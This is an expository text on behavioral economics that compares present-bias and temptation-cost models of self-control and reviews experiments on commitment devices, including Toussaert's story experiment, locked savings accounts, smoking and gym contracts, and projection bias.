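Present-bias and temptation-cost models differ most clearly in their predictions about people who will resist temptation. As Ericson and Laibson point out, a present-biased person pays for a commitment only if it will change what she does. Someone with temptation costs may pay for one that leaves her behavior unchanged and only makes her evening easier. Naive people are an exception in both cases.

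The models also differ on who benefits from a restriction. Toussaert gives the example of a ban on smoking in public places. Under present bias, the ban helps smokers who are trying to quit and would otherwise fail. If resisting temptation is itself a burden, the ban also helps former smokers who would have abstained anyway. A researcher who counted only the relapses the ban prevented would miss this benefit. A tax might not provide it, because a former smoker who already abstains has no consumption left to reduce, and the cigarettes are still there to tempt her.

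Resisting temptation could even be pleasant. Ericson and Laibson suggest that someone might take pride in exercising when she could have napped. She would rather have the option to nap and turn it down, so a helper who removed that option would make her worse off, even though she would exercise either way.

### An untold story and a dull task

Toussaert's tempting-story experiment is directly relevant to the disagreement over people who will resist temptation. At New York University, 120 participants each wrote down a strange event from their own lives. An assistant chose the most entertaining story, and the experimenter read it in front of everyone, acting surprised. The participants then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second for 45 minutes. They had to enter the last number they had seen at five random moments, for $2 per correct answer. Anyone who read the story during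 the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access with the lower pay, and a choice during the task. They also said how much money they would give up, or how many extra minutes they would work, to get a menu they had ranked higher. Half the time, the computer gave participants the choice, whatever their ranking. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, with better odds for those ranked higher. Toussaert could therefore observe people facing a choice they had asked to avoid.

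The table groups the rankings by what they suggest. The last column treats two menus as tied if the participant would pay nothing to swap one for the other, and as strictly ranked if she would pay.

| Ranking, best to worst | Interpretation | As first ranked | Using willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story; choice; story | Tempted, expects to resist | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| No story; choice and story tied | Tempted, expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
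| No story and choice tied; story | Not tempted | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Choice first | Wants to keep the option open | 34.2% | about 17% |
| No story; story; choice | Dislikes having to choose | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| All other rankings | Various | 11.7% | about 19% |

If people had answered at random, 7.7% of them would have given each of the 13 possible rankings. Three to five times that share gave the ranking that Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts for someone who resists temptation. Fewer than 7.7% gave the ranking that the standard model of sophisticated present bias predicts.

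A ranking with the choice in the middle does not by itself prove that resisting takes effort. In the lunch example, the menus were worth 10, 5 and 4. Someone who finds it effortless to resist on some days and impossible on others, and expects to give in five times out of six, would give the menus the same values, since 10 × 1/6 + 4 × 5/6 = 5. Toussaert therefore also asked participants to guess what another person with the same ranking would do, and paid them for correct guesses. Of the 43 who first gave the self-control ranking, 42 guessed that such a person would not read the story. Twenty-seven of the 43 were then given the choice, and one read the story. Among the other participants given the choice, 25% read it.

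The payments support the same conclusion. Participants with the self-control ranking who were interested in the story would pay an average of 20 cents to lose access to it, compared with 7 cents among those who were not interested. How likely they thought they were to give in made no such difference. About 32% of the people who had the choice answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52% of those with no access to the story. This gap was only marginally significant once Toussaert allowed for differences in how participants had ranked the menus, but it suggests that part of the cost of self-control was distraction.

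The experiment is good evidence that some people want to avoid temptations they can resist, but much weaker evidence that present bias is rare. Everything happened within two hours, which left little time for anyone's ranking to change, and the downside of reading the story was obvious. Toussaert suggests that temptation-cost models may work best in stable settings with short delays, and that present bias may matter more where people have many distractions and chances to procrastinate.

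*Information and Temptation* (2023) later found a similar pattern with information that people would rather not have. Almost half of the participants ranked menus in a way that implied such information tempted them, but only a small share of these participants went on to make inconsistent choices. For the rest, the cost of self-control was large enough to matter economically. This makes it less likely that Toussaert's result was specific to gossip and a boring task.

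Zhang and Greiner (2020), in *Time inconsistency, sophistication, and commitment*, measured whether 87 participants were time inconsistent about delayed gift cards, then offered them commitments. Between 16% and 31% of the inconsistent participants accepted a free commitment that would have prevented the predicted reversal. Inconsistent participants were no more likely to accept commitments than the others. This is weak evidence against the idea that demand for commitment comes mainly from people who foresee their own reversals, because gift cards have much the same drawbacks as money for measuring present bias.

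### How much menu choices can reveal

Some of the rankings in Toussaert's experiment may not reflect real preferences. Participants had no strict incentive to report a tie, so a person who did not care might still have ranked one menu above another. Of the 43 who gave the self-control ranking, 18 would not give up even a cent or a minute to avoid the choice, which is the main reason for giving a range of 23% to 36%. The lower figure could be too low, since a person may have a real preference but not think it worth a cent or a minute. Some participants who ranked having the choice first explained that they had not yet made up their minds, which is different from valuing flexibility.

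Curiosity is a more difficult problem. Toussaert meant it to be the temptation, but a curious participant could also have had a financial reason to avoid the story, if she expected to concentrate badly with it within reach and so earn less. A model with no special cost of self-control could then explain her request as a way to protect her wages. The productivity results are consistent with this explanation, but also with an unpleasant struggle that happened to make people less accurate, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

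*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that set betweenness may also exclude some ordinary kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves accept that temptations might add up. A dieter might cope with a menu of salad and a burger, or one of salad and cake, but find a menu of all three worse than either. Set betweenness rules this out, because it requires the combined menu to be at least as good as the worse of the other two. It also rules out the ranking of the 7% to 8% of Toussaert's participants who would rather have been made to read the story than left to choose. Guilt could explain their ranking, since a person can blame herself for reading the story only if she could have refused.

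Even if the model is right, v is hard to measure. A person's order at lunch depends only on u + v. A woman with the values in the example orders salad because its total is 10 and the burger's is 9. Someone with no cravings who values the salad at 10 and the burger at 9 also orders salad, so a record of their lunches would not show that one of them struggles every day. To separate u from v, an observer needs to see choices between menus, including menus with risky items. Suppose the restaurant replaces the burger with a mystery dish that has a 90% chance of being the burger (v = 5) and a 10% chance of being a pizza (v = 7). The strongest temptation rises from 5 to 5.2, and if she still orders salad, the menu's value to her falls by 0.2. Dividing that fall by the 10% chance of pizza shows that the pizza's v is 2 higher than the burger's, but few people could report how much they value a menu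 that precisely.

Willingness to pay is a rougher measure. If someone is sure she will resist a temptation, the most she would pay to remove it equals the cost of resisting it. Toussaert's participants with the self-control ranking would pay 14 cents on average, but she offered no price above 50 cents, so removing the strongest temptations may have been worth more than she could record. Even this method fails if a person always gives in. Once the burger's v is above 6, the values of all three lunch menus no longer change as the craving grows, so the person's choices among them cannot distinguish a v of 8 from a v of 80.

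The models are also hard to tell apart when people give in to temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer show that when resisting is prohibitively hard, their model implies the same behavior as Strotz's, in which preferences do change. Testing the cue-triggered account also requires knowing whether the person was in the hot mode. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* presents a more general model of this type, and the tests that fully characterize it combine choices with non-choice data.

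## What happens when people are offered commitment devices

Toussaert's participants chose between menus for a task that was over within two hours. Economists have also offered bank clients, smokers, office workers and rickshaw drivers commitment devices that lasted for weeks or months.

### How each kind of device works

Bryan and colleagues place commitment devices on a scale from hard to soft. The hardest remove an option, while the softest only cause a person some discomfort if she breaks her plan.

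Some devices restrict access. Someone whose savings are in an account that stays closed until December can't spend them in October, however much she wants to. Cutting up a credit card, or taking a fixed amount of cash to a party, has a similar effect. These devices restrict only what she has already put out of reach, so a locked account doesn't make her deposit anything.

A self-imposed penalty leaves the tempting option available but makes it less attractive. The penalty usually falls due later, so present bias shrinks it too. Suppose a cigarette gives 5 units of pleasure now and does 8 units of harm later, and the smoker has β = 0.5. She counts the later harm as only 4, so she smokes. A later fine of 1 raises that to only 4.5, so she still smokes and pays the fine. The fine must exceed 2 to stop her. If she believed her β was 0.6, she would expect a fine of 0.5 to be enough.

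A deadline has no effect until the last day, when putting the work off again means losing money or grade points. Several deadlines spread over a term can replace one late rush with a series of smaller tasks.

Soft devices don't remove options or make them more expensive. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a savings account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation". The saver can empty it at any time, but she may feel worse about spending the trip money on something else. A phone limit that the user can dismiss with one tap is also soft. Bryan and colleagues think soft devices are more common than hard ones, although economists have little satisfactory theory to explain them.

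### Locking up savings

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), tested a locked savings account with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had randomly divided into three groups. The bank offered the first group the new account, sent marketers to encourage the second to save more in their ordinary accounts, and left the third alone. The new account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Clients chose a date or a target amount and could not withdraw money until they reached it, except in emergencies.

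Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group left alone, a difference equal to about 80% of what clients had held at the start. The comparison includes people who turned the account down, so the difference does not merely reflect keen savers choosing to open one. The estimate is imprecise, however, and the average gain over the marketing group was not statistically significant. But clients assigned to the offer were about 6 percentage points more likely than those in the marketing group to have increased their balance, a measure that a few large savers cannot distort.

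Much of the gain must have come from a minority, because half of the accounts received no deposits after the opening 100 pesos. Clients could have arranged automatic transfers from another account, but only two did, and many said they did not use their other accounts regularly enough. Far more clients, 167 of the 202, bought a locked box to which only the bank had the key, although the box was easy to break open.

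Some clients may have wanted to protect their money from other people. The research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action summarizes further results from the experiment in *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*. It reports that married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account. But Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open one.

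Locked savings were also popular in a later Philippine trial with 913 people. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, 42% accepted an account that restricted withdrawals and 27% accepted one that required regular installments. The economist Anett John, who ran the trial, found that the installment account greatly increased average savings, but 55% of its clients defaulted and lost money.

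### Putting money at stake

Green Bank also offered smokers a penalty contract, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. The bank's marketers approached 2,000 smokers and offered the contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

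Eighty-three people (11%) signed, and on average they put about 550 pesos at risk, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Most of the offers included a weekly visit from a bank employee to collect deposits. Only 4% signed when offered the contract without the visits, so the convenience or social pressure of the visits may have been part of the appeal.

Two-thirds of those who signed failed the six-month test. Even so, smokers who had received the offer were 3 to 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass a surprise test at twelve months, when no money depended on the result. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers counted people they could not test.

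It is less clear that the penalty caused the difference. In the largest wave of the experiment, counting everyone untested as a smoker, 18.4% of signers passed the test at twelve months, compared with 10.7% of those who turned the contract down and 8.5% of the control group. Because nine in ten people turned it down, they account for about two-thirds of the gap between the smokers offered the contract and the control group. The difference between those who declined and the control group could be chance. Giné and colleagues also suggest that knowing about the contract may have encouraged some people to try quitting without it. They disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was one of its advisers.

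*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month experiment in which researchers watched the same people accept and decline commitment many times. The 102 workers, at a data-entry firm in Mysore, India, earned a fixed amount for each accurate field they typed. On randomly chosen days, they could set themselves a target. They earned only the usual rate if they reached it, and half that rate on everything they had typed that day if they fell short. On other days they had no target or one imposed by the researchers.

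Workers set themselves a target 36% of the time, and having the option to do so raised output by 2% on average. If all of that gain came from days when they set a target, output on those days rose by about 6%, as much as an 18% increase in the piece rate would have achieved. Workers missed their own targets only 2.6% of the time. Imposed targets also raised output when they were high enough, but workers missed them 9% to 14% of the time and did not earn significantly more.

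The workers who chose targets seem largely to have been those who needed them. Kaur and colleagues randomly assigned workers to different paydays and found that output rose 8% from the beginning to the end of the pay week. Workers with larger than average increases were 49% more likely to set targets, and the connection grew stronger as they gained experience. Confusion about the contract would not easily explain this. However, output rose steadily through the week, whereas the β-δ model predicts a jump on payday.

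Neither the smokers nor the typists had to pay for the commitment if they kept to it. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, tested whether people would pay for such a commitment. He asked 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, to visit an office every day for three weeks and take a breathalyzer test. One randomly chosen group earned more if they arrived sober, and another received similar pay whether sober or not. The rest chose between the two arrangements each week.

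Over half of the men chose the sobriety payments even when they could not earn more from them than from the unconditional payment. More than a third still chose them when the unconditional payment was higher than the most they could earn by staying sober, which meant giving up about 10% of their daily income even if they arrived sober every day. This is the clearest evidence among the experiments described here that people will pay for commitment.

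The incentives increased the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. Total drinking hardly changed, because the men mostly postponed it until later in the day. Their savings at the office still rose by more than 50%, with no significant change in earnings. Schilbach had also given some of the men savings accounts that stayed locked until the end of the study. The lock raised savings on its own, but not among men who were already receiving sobriety incentives. This suggests that alcohol was one reason the men had trouble saving.

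### Setting one's own deadlines

In a 2002 study by Ariely and Wertenbroch, 37 of 51 MBA students set themselves binding deadlines for class assignments, with grade points at stake. Giné and colleagues report that the deadlines improved the students' work, although they did not always choose the best dates. Kaur and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Ariely and Wertenbroch paid university students up to $10 to proofread texts over three weeks. Students who could set intermediate deadlines did better.

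Burger, Charness and Lynham (2009) paid students to study and imposed deadlines on them, and their performance fell. The students did not choose these deadlines, so the result does not contradict Ariely and Wertenbroch's. Like the imposed targets in Mysore, it suggests that a restriction people use well when they choose it may not work as well when someone else imposes it.

### Why experiments find more demand than markets do

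Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) collected take-up rates from 31 studies in *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?*, an early version of their gym paper. On average, weighting every study equally, 35% of participants accepted a penalty and 46% accepted a restriction on their choices. People were less likely to accept when their own money was at stake. Take-up rates varied widely across the studies, from under 10% to 91%.

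| What participants put at stake | Accepted a penalty | Accepted a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Their own money | 22% | 42% |
| Money or goods from the researchers | 44% | 63% |
| Something else, such as grades or time | 42% | 45% |
| All studies | 35% | 46% |

In a 2015 exercise experiment by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor at a Fortune 500 company, 12% of workers agreed to risk money they had earned, one of the lowest take-up rates. Carrera and colleagues cite it as one of the studies in which people who showed the least sign of present bias were sometimes more likely to accept a commitment, the opposite of the pattern in Mysore.

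Every contract in the tally was free to accept, but in ordinary markets people rarely buy a device whose only purpose is to restrict them. They do use arrangements that restrict them while serving another purpose. Ashraf and colleagues mention mortgages, retirement plans, the American habit of having too much tax withheld from pay, and the Christmas Clubs of the early twentieth century, which tied savers to a schedule of deposits. Kaur and colleagues point out that employers have their own reasons to impose discipline, since a worker's lapses cost the firm money. Fixed hours and minimum output requirements may therefore help workers who never asked for a commitment device.

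Laibson's 2015 simulations showed how much Strotz's point about keeping options open can matter. A little uncertainty about the future can eliminate demand for commitment, even among people who know they are present-biased. Laibson called commitment a "hothouse flower that survives only under special parameterizations". Carrera and colleagues proved a more general version of the result and illustrated it with an example that can be put in dollars. A visit to the gym brings later benefits worth $8. Depending on the day, the effort and inconvenience of going cost anything from $0 to $10, with every amount equally likely. The gym member knows she is present-biased, with β̃ = 0.8, so she expects to go only if the cost is below 0.8 × $8 = $6.40. The table shows what would happen if she bound herself in advance to go whatever the cost.

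| Cost of going | Share of days | Without commitment | Average effect of being forced to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $6.40 | 64% | She goes | None |
| $6.40 to $8 | 16% | She skips a worthwhile visit | Gains $0.80 |
| Over $8 | 20% | She skips a visit that isn't worthwhile | Loses $1.00 |

On average, commitment gains her about 13 cents a day but loses her 20, so she turns it down. A fine for missing a visit would not help either, because she would sometimes pay it on days when she was right to stay at home. If a visit were worth $9, the gain would rise to 16 cents and the loss would fall to 5, so she would accept the commitment.

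Naivete reduces demand further, since a member who believed her β was 1 would expect only the 20-cent loss. Even a device that made her go only on the right days would be worth just 13 cents a day, so a small fee or some paperwork could cancel out the benefit.

The office in Mysore provides some field evidence that uncertainty matters. Workers were about as likely to set a target in the morning as on the previous evening, when they did not yet know whether the network would be slow or their commute delayed. When there was little such uncertainty, they were more likely to set targets the evening before. Kaur and colleagues found this pattern only after looking for an explanation, so it is suggestive at best.

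Flexibility may explain why few people buy commitment, but it makes the high take-up in experiments harder to explain. Researchers offer the devices free, often in person, and spare participants much of the trouble of finding one. Some participants may also accept by mistake or to be agreeable, as the take-up of Carrera and colleagues' contracts for *fewer* gym visits suggests.

### Whether people endorsed the change

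The experiments show that many people accept commitment devices and often behave differently as a result, but they do not test whether people endorse the change. A penalty can affect even someone who should never have agreed to it. For example, a typist who set a target because she misunderstood the terms would still work harder to avoid losing half her pay.

In the Philippines, 110 of the accounts locked until a date the client chose had matured by the end of the first year, and clients locked up the money again in all but one. That decision is better evidence of endorsement than the original one, because by then clients had lived with the restriction and were free to leave. But half of all the accounts held only about $2, so many clients may not have thought withdrawing the money was worth a trip to the bank.

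In Mysore, 76% of the 70 workers who answered a final survey agreed that on some days they did not work as hard as they would like. They stated directly what they wanted, but in a survey rather than while deciding whether to keep typing.

The rickshaw drivers' behavior is the hardest to interpret. They paid to be sober during the day and then drank about as much as before in the evening. The breathalyzer readings don't show whether they wanted only to keep alcohol away from their work, or wanted to drink less and found a way around their own rule.

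## Whether taking up a commitment shows what people endorse

It is hard to tell what the rickshaw drivers wanted, partly because each man could only accept or refuse the offer. Whether he accepts depends on how he wants to behave later, how he expects to behave, and whether he has judged the offer correctly. Carrera and colleagues designed their gym study to measure these three things separately. They tracked four weeks of visits by 1,248 members of a fitness center in the American Midwest with ties to a private university.

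### Wanted, expected and actual behavior

At the start of a month, a gym member has a number of visits she would like to make and a number she expects to make. The card reader at the door records how many she actually makes. The present-bias model predicts how the three numbers compare.

| Person | Wanted and expected visits | Expected and actual visits |
|---|---|---|
| Time consistent | Equal | Equal |
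| Present-biased and sophisticated | Wants more than she expects | Equal |
| Present-biased and naive | Equal | Expects more than she makes |
| Present-biased and partially naive | Wants more than she expects | Expects more than she makes |

On average, participants expected to make 11.5 visits in the four weeks without a reward, and those who received none made 7.2. With a reward of $7 a visit, the averages were 17.7 expected visits and 13.3 actual visits. Naivete about present bias would produce this gap between expected and actual visits, but so would projection bias, if members who felt energetic while answering assumed they would feel that way all month.

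The number of visits people wanted to make is harder to measure. The researchers asked participants for their attendance goals, but people can state a goal without giving anything up. The researchers therefore inferred what participants wanted from how much they would pay.

### What an extra dollar per visit is worth

Suppose a member expects to visit eight times and someone offers her an extra $1 per visit. If she is time consistent, the offer is worth about $8 to her. Any additional visit the dollar may prompt adds little value, because she would have been nearly indifferent about going that day. If she values the offer at $10, the other $2 is what she would pay to change her own behavior. Carrera and colleagues call this excess the behavior change premium.

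The premium follows from the β-δ model. Suppose a visit brings later benefits worth b and a reward of p. A member who believes her present bias is β̃ expects to go only when the effort costs her less than β̃(b + p). Raising the reward slightly adds visits that cost β̃(b + p) in effort and bring b + p in return, so in advance she values each added visit at (1 − β̃)(b + p). The premium is zero for a completely naive member (β̃ = 1) because she thinks she will already go whenever it is worthwhile.

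Participants stated how much each of six rewards, from $1 to $12 per gym visit, was worth to them as a fixed sum. With the $1 reward, they expected to make 12.92 visits on average, and so earn $12.92, but they valued the reward at $18.30. A wish to exercise more does not explain all of the $5.38 difference, because even people who expected the reward to leave their attendance unchanged valued it at more than they expected to earn from it. They may have liked accepting an offer.

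To remove this effect, Carrera and colleagues looked only at increases from one reward to a larger one. The premium was then $1.20 for each extra dollar of reward per visit. Participants expected each extra dollar to add about 0.67 visits, so they were willing to pay $1.78 for each added visit.

Other answers suggest that the premium measures what it should. It was close to zero among people who did not expect a larger reward to change their behavior. It was higher among people whose goals were further above their forecasts, and among those whose forecasts were less overoptimistic.

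### Who accepted the contracts

Of the members offered each commitment contract, 64% chose to make their $80 depend on at least 8 visits, 49% on at least 12 and 32% on at least 16. The researchers also assigned the 12-visit contract to some participants at random, which raised their attendance by 3.51 visits on average. On these figures alone, the contracts look like a success, since many people chose them and attendance rose.

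But the members who most wanted to change were hardly more likely to accept. A member whose premium was one standard deviation above the average was only about 2 percentage points more likely to do so. The most overoptimistic members were more likely than others to accept, but they would have been less likely to if the contracts attracted people aware of their weakness. And when the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random, people who had turned it down responded about as strongly as those who had wanted it.

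Demand for contracts to make *fewer* visits is even harder to explain as self-control, because people who accepted a contract for more visits were also more likely than others to accept one for fewer.

Carrera and colleagues checked whether participants had confused the contracts for more visits with those for fewer. Participants who expected to go often were more likely to accept the contracts for more visits and less likely to accept those for fewer, so they seem to have noticed the difference. Excluding the few who failed checks of attention or comprehension lowered demand for the contracts for fewer visits only slightly, from 31% to 30%. Members who expected to exceed the limit by two or four visits were nearly as likely to accept these contracts as those who expected to stay within it, so demand did not come only from people who would have met the terms anyway.

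Measurement error could hide a link between the premium and acceptance. About a third of the individual valuations implied a negative premium, and a person's premium at one reward only weakly predicted their premium at another. But the measured premium was still clearly related to goals and to the accuracy of forecasts, so error probably does not explain the whole result. The data also showed no link among people who accepted a contract for more visits and refused the matching one for fewer.

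A randomized lesson provides the strongest evidence. In the second and third waves of the study, half of the participants saw a graph of their visits over the previous twenty weeks and estimated their weekly average from it. They also read that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by one visit a week. The lesson raised the premium people would pay to change their behavior by $1.36, from $0.66 for each extra dollar per visit, but it lowered acceptance of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points. In the first wave, the lesson included only the graph, which changed neither people's forecasts nor their choices.

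### Why awareness can reduce demand for a penalty

Staking $2 on a gym visit amounts to paying $2 now and getting it back for going. The refund makes a visit more likely, which a member who knows her self-control is weak will value. But she also knows she may stay at home and lose the money.

In the earlier gym example, each visit brings later benefits worth $8 and takes effort equivalent to $0 to $10, with every amount equally likely. Suppose someone offers the member a contract with a $2 fine for each missed visit. Under the contract, she expects to go whenever the effort is below β̃ × $10, rather than β̃ × $8. The table shows how the offer looks to her in advance, depending on what she believes about herself.

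| Believed present bias (β̃) | Expects to go without the fine | Expects to go with the fine | Value of the added visits, per day | Expected fines, per day | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 80% of days | 100% of days | −$0.20 | $0.00 | −$0.20 |
| 0.8 | 64% of days | 80% of days | +$0.13 | $0.40 | −$0.27 |
| 0.5 | 40% of days | 50% of days | +$0.35 | $1.00 | −$0.65 |

As the member becomes more aware, she values the added visits more, but the fines she expects to pay rise faster. She should turn down the contract whatever she believes. But if people sometimes misjudge an offer by a few dimes, they will more often accept one that costs them 20 cents than one that costs them 65. The lesson in overoptimism would then reduce demand for contracts, as Carrera and colleagues observed.

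The example depends on effort being unpredictable. If a visit were certain to cost between $5 and $6, a sophisticated member could set a fine large enough to be sure of going, and would never have to pay it. Someone who thought she had no present bias would see no reason to sign, so awareness of the bias would increase demand for commitment.

### How mistakes create false demand

Random mistakes don't cancel out when people can answer only yes or no. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract and that everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Then 4.5% of people accept because they want it and 9.5% accept by mistake. Observed demand is 14%, nearly three times the true figure, and about two-thirds of those who accept don't want the contract.

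Mistakes can also explain why the same people accepted opposite contracts. Suppose nobody wants either contract. Half the participants think carefully and refuse both, while the other half accept or refuse each one at random. A quarter of all participants will accept any given contract. Half of those who accept the contract for more visits will also accept the one for fewer, compared with a sixth of those who refuse the contract for more visits.

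Some people may also accept a commitment device because they feel pressure to, or because they trust that researchers would not offer something useless. The way the device is offered also affects how many people take it up. In *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 36.2% of students signed up for a commitment device when they had to opt in, and 52.9% stayed enrolled when they had to opt out to leave. The wording of the form probably did not change how many of them wanted to behave differently.

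Carrera and colleagues counted 33 studies of how many people accept commitment contracts. Only 17 mentioned confusion, social pressure or something similar as a possible reason for accepting, and eight discussed such a reason in depth. Evidence is divided on whether people with stronger present bias are more likely to accept. The work experiment by Augenblick and colleagues and the one in Mysore found that they were, while Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger found the opposite in 2019.

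### What the contracts cost the people who took them

Carrera and colleagues used the forecasts, visits and prices to estimate a present bias β of 0.55, a perceived present bias β̃ of 0.84 and a later benefit of $9.66 per visit. With no reward, a member with these values skips the gym when going would cost her more than $5.31 in effort (0.55 × $9.66). She expects to skip it only when the cost is above $8.11 (0.84 × $9.66), and in advance, she wants to skip it only when it is above $9.66.

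On average, the contracts made the people who accepted them worse off by the long-run criterion, which removes present bias from a person's preferences.

| Minimum visits in four weeks | Accepted | Average loss per person who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | $7.91 |
| 12 | 49% | $18.69 |
| 16 | 32% | $10.51 |

By a rough calculation, people could exercise more under the 12-visit contract and still end up worse off. About 35% of those who accepted it missed the target, so the average penalty across everyone who accepted was $28. The contract added about 3.5 visits per person. Members would have skipped these visits without it, so each visit must have taken at least $5.31 worth of effort and brought a net gain of no more than $4.35. The added visits were therefore worth at most about $15 per person, which is less than the average penalty.

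The contracts also led members to put off visits early in the four weeks. Once they were close to losing $80, they went even on days when a visit wasn't worth the effort. A fixed reward for each visit avoids this rush, and Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering one to everyone would produce the same rise in attendance far more efficiently. They also point out that a penalty is a loss to the member but not to society, since someone else can use the money. Counting that money, the contracts brought a modest overall gain.

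The estimated losses depend on the assumptions that going to the gym is never enjoyable in itself and that people made no further errors in valuing the contract once they had it. They also depend on the $9.66, which comes from members' own valuations. If each visit were really worth about $5 more than members thought, the extra visits would roughly make up for the loss on the 12-visit contract. The estimates are therefore better evidence that accepting a contract does not guarantee a benefit than of the exact amount people lost.

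In 2024, Brodeur reanalyzed Carrera and colleagues' study and confirmed all of its main results. That makes a coding error unlikely, but it does not show that members of another gym would respond the same way.

### Penalties too small to work

In Anett John's savings trial in the Philippines, each client who opened an installment account chose a savings goal, a schedule of deposits, and a penalty to be paid to charity if they broke the schedule. 55% of them defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

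More than half of the defaults came immediately after the client opened the account, so few of the defaulters saved more before they paid the penalty. Most of the other clients completed their plans. John argues that bad luck, such as illness or a lost job, would not easily produce this pattern. She thinks many clients chose penalties too small to make them save.

The smoker for whom a cigarette gives 5 units of pleasure now and does 8 units of harm later illustrates her theory. If the smoker believes her β is 0.6, she expects a later fine of 0.4 to stop her, because 0.6 × 8.4 is just over 5. If her β is really 0.59, the same calculation gives 4.96. She then smokes as she would have without the fine and also has to pay it, so a small error about her β makes the contract a pure loss. She could have chosen a larger fine, but that would cost her more if something unexpected made her break the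 plan.

In 2009, Heidhues and Kőszegi showed in theory that commitment is likely to harm people who are only partly aware of their present bias. John adds that uncertainty may lead people who are almost fully aware to refuse commitment, because they know how large the penalty would have to be to work. In her model, people who are only slightly aware of their bias are most at risk, because they readily sign weak contracts and then break them.

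The behavior of John's clients broadly fits this account. She measured sophistication by combining signs of time inconsistency with people's own sense of how tempted they were. For a given level of inconsistency, more sophisticated people were less likely to open the installment account, but if they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Present bias alone predicted who would default but not who would sign up.

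When John later let clients order the account in advance for a second round, their responses also suggested that many had joined by mistake the first time. She considers other explanations, including persuasive marketers and conflict within households. If clients first joined because marketers persuaded them, their signatures would still be poor evidence that they endorsed the plan.

The harm is easy to miss because offering the account raised savings on average. By their goal dates, people offered the account had saved 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, even after penalties. Offering an account that only restricted withdrawals raised savings by 148 pesos. Much of the larger gain came from the minority who completed their installment plans.

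Failure is also common in other settings. John reports a study of commercial weight-loss bets in which people staked an average of $143 and only 20% won. In another study, only 34% of people who had paid in advance for preventive visits to a doctor attended any of them. But John warns against treating every failure as a loss of welfare, since someone who misses a target may still have gained from trying to reach it.

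### Better evidence of a wish to change

None of these results shows that people are content with how they behave. Carrera and colleagues' participants wanted to go to the gym more often than they expected to, and would pay a modest premium of $1.78 per added visit. This premium is much better evidence of that wish than the signed contracts are, since it rose when people learned about their overoptimism and vanished when they expected no change. People's mistakes can also cancel out when their valuations are averaged. If half of them overvalue a worthless incentive by $5 and the other half undervalue it by $5, their average valuation is still zero, although half would accept the incentive in a yes-or-no choice.

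This works only if people can give answers that are too low as well as too high. A researcher who lets people pay for a commitment but not to avoid one will count errors in only one direction. The same problem arises when all the targets on offer point the same way, as in Mysore, where the typists could commit only to typing more.

Carrera and colleagues limit their conclusion to the contracts and setting they studied, and accept that commitment contracts may work better elsewhere. They also note that acceptance may be more informative after people have had practice, as the typists in Mysore had. Gym members offered a contract for the first time have not had that practice.

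A researcher who wants to know whether people would like to behave differently should therefore record their forecasts of their own behavior, compare those forecasts with what they do, and measure how much they value small changes in incentives to estimate the premium. Where a contract is the only practical option, also offering the opposite contract gives an idea of how much of the demand comes from error or a readiness to say yes. It also helps to tell people how accurate their past forecasts were and to repeat the offer after they have lived with its terms.

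The premium is reliable for groups but not for individuals, since a single person's valuations contain too much error. It is therefore of limited use to the friend holding the cigarettes, who has only one smoker to observe. Even if measured perfectly, the premium would reflect only what the smoker wants in advance for her later self. A gym member who would pay for more visits next week is not yet making the effort when she answers, and nobody can tell from the price she names whether she has given that effort enough weight.

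## Mispredicting one's own future preferences

The gym member may also misjudge how much effort a workout will take, underestimating it if she answers while rested and overestimating it if she answers while tired. Her advance choice can therefore be a mistake even if she gives no extra weight to the present.

Hunger, craving, fear and sexual arousal can change what people want within minutes. A hot-cold empathy gap occurs when someone in a calm ("cold") state misjudges what they would want in an aroused ("hot") one, or the reverse. George Loewenstein and his co-workers chose the name because the problem resembles the difficulty of understanding another person's feelings. After a huge dinner, people may say they will skip breakfast, then wake up hungry and eat it as usual. Hungry shoppers make the opposite mistake when they buy food they won't want later.

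*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes an experiment in which participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they did not foresee how curious the questions would make them. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that the opposite mistake is less common because people in a hot state, such as hunger or curiosity, seldom plan ahead.

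### The projection-bias model

Projection bias is a broader idea that also covers slow changes, such as getting used to a higher income. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, such as hungry or full. A person who is now in state s′ predicts that in state s the utility will be

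ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

If α is 0, she predicts correctly. If α is 1, she assumes that her tastes will stay as they are now.

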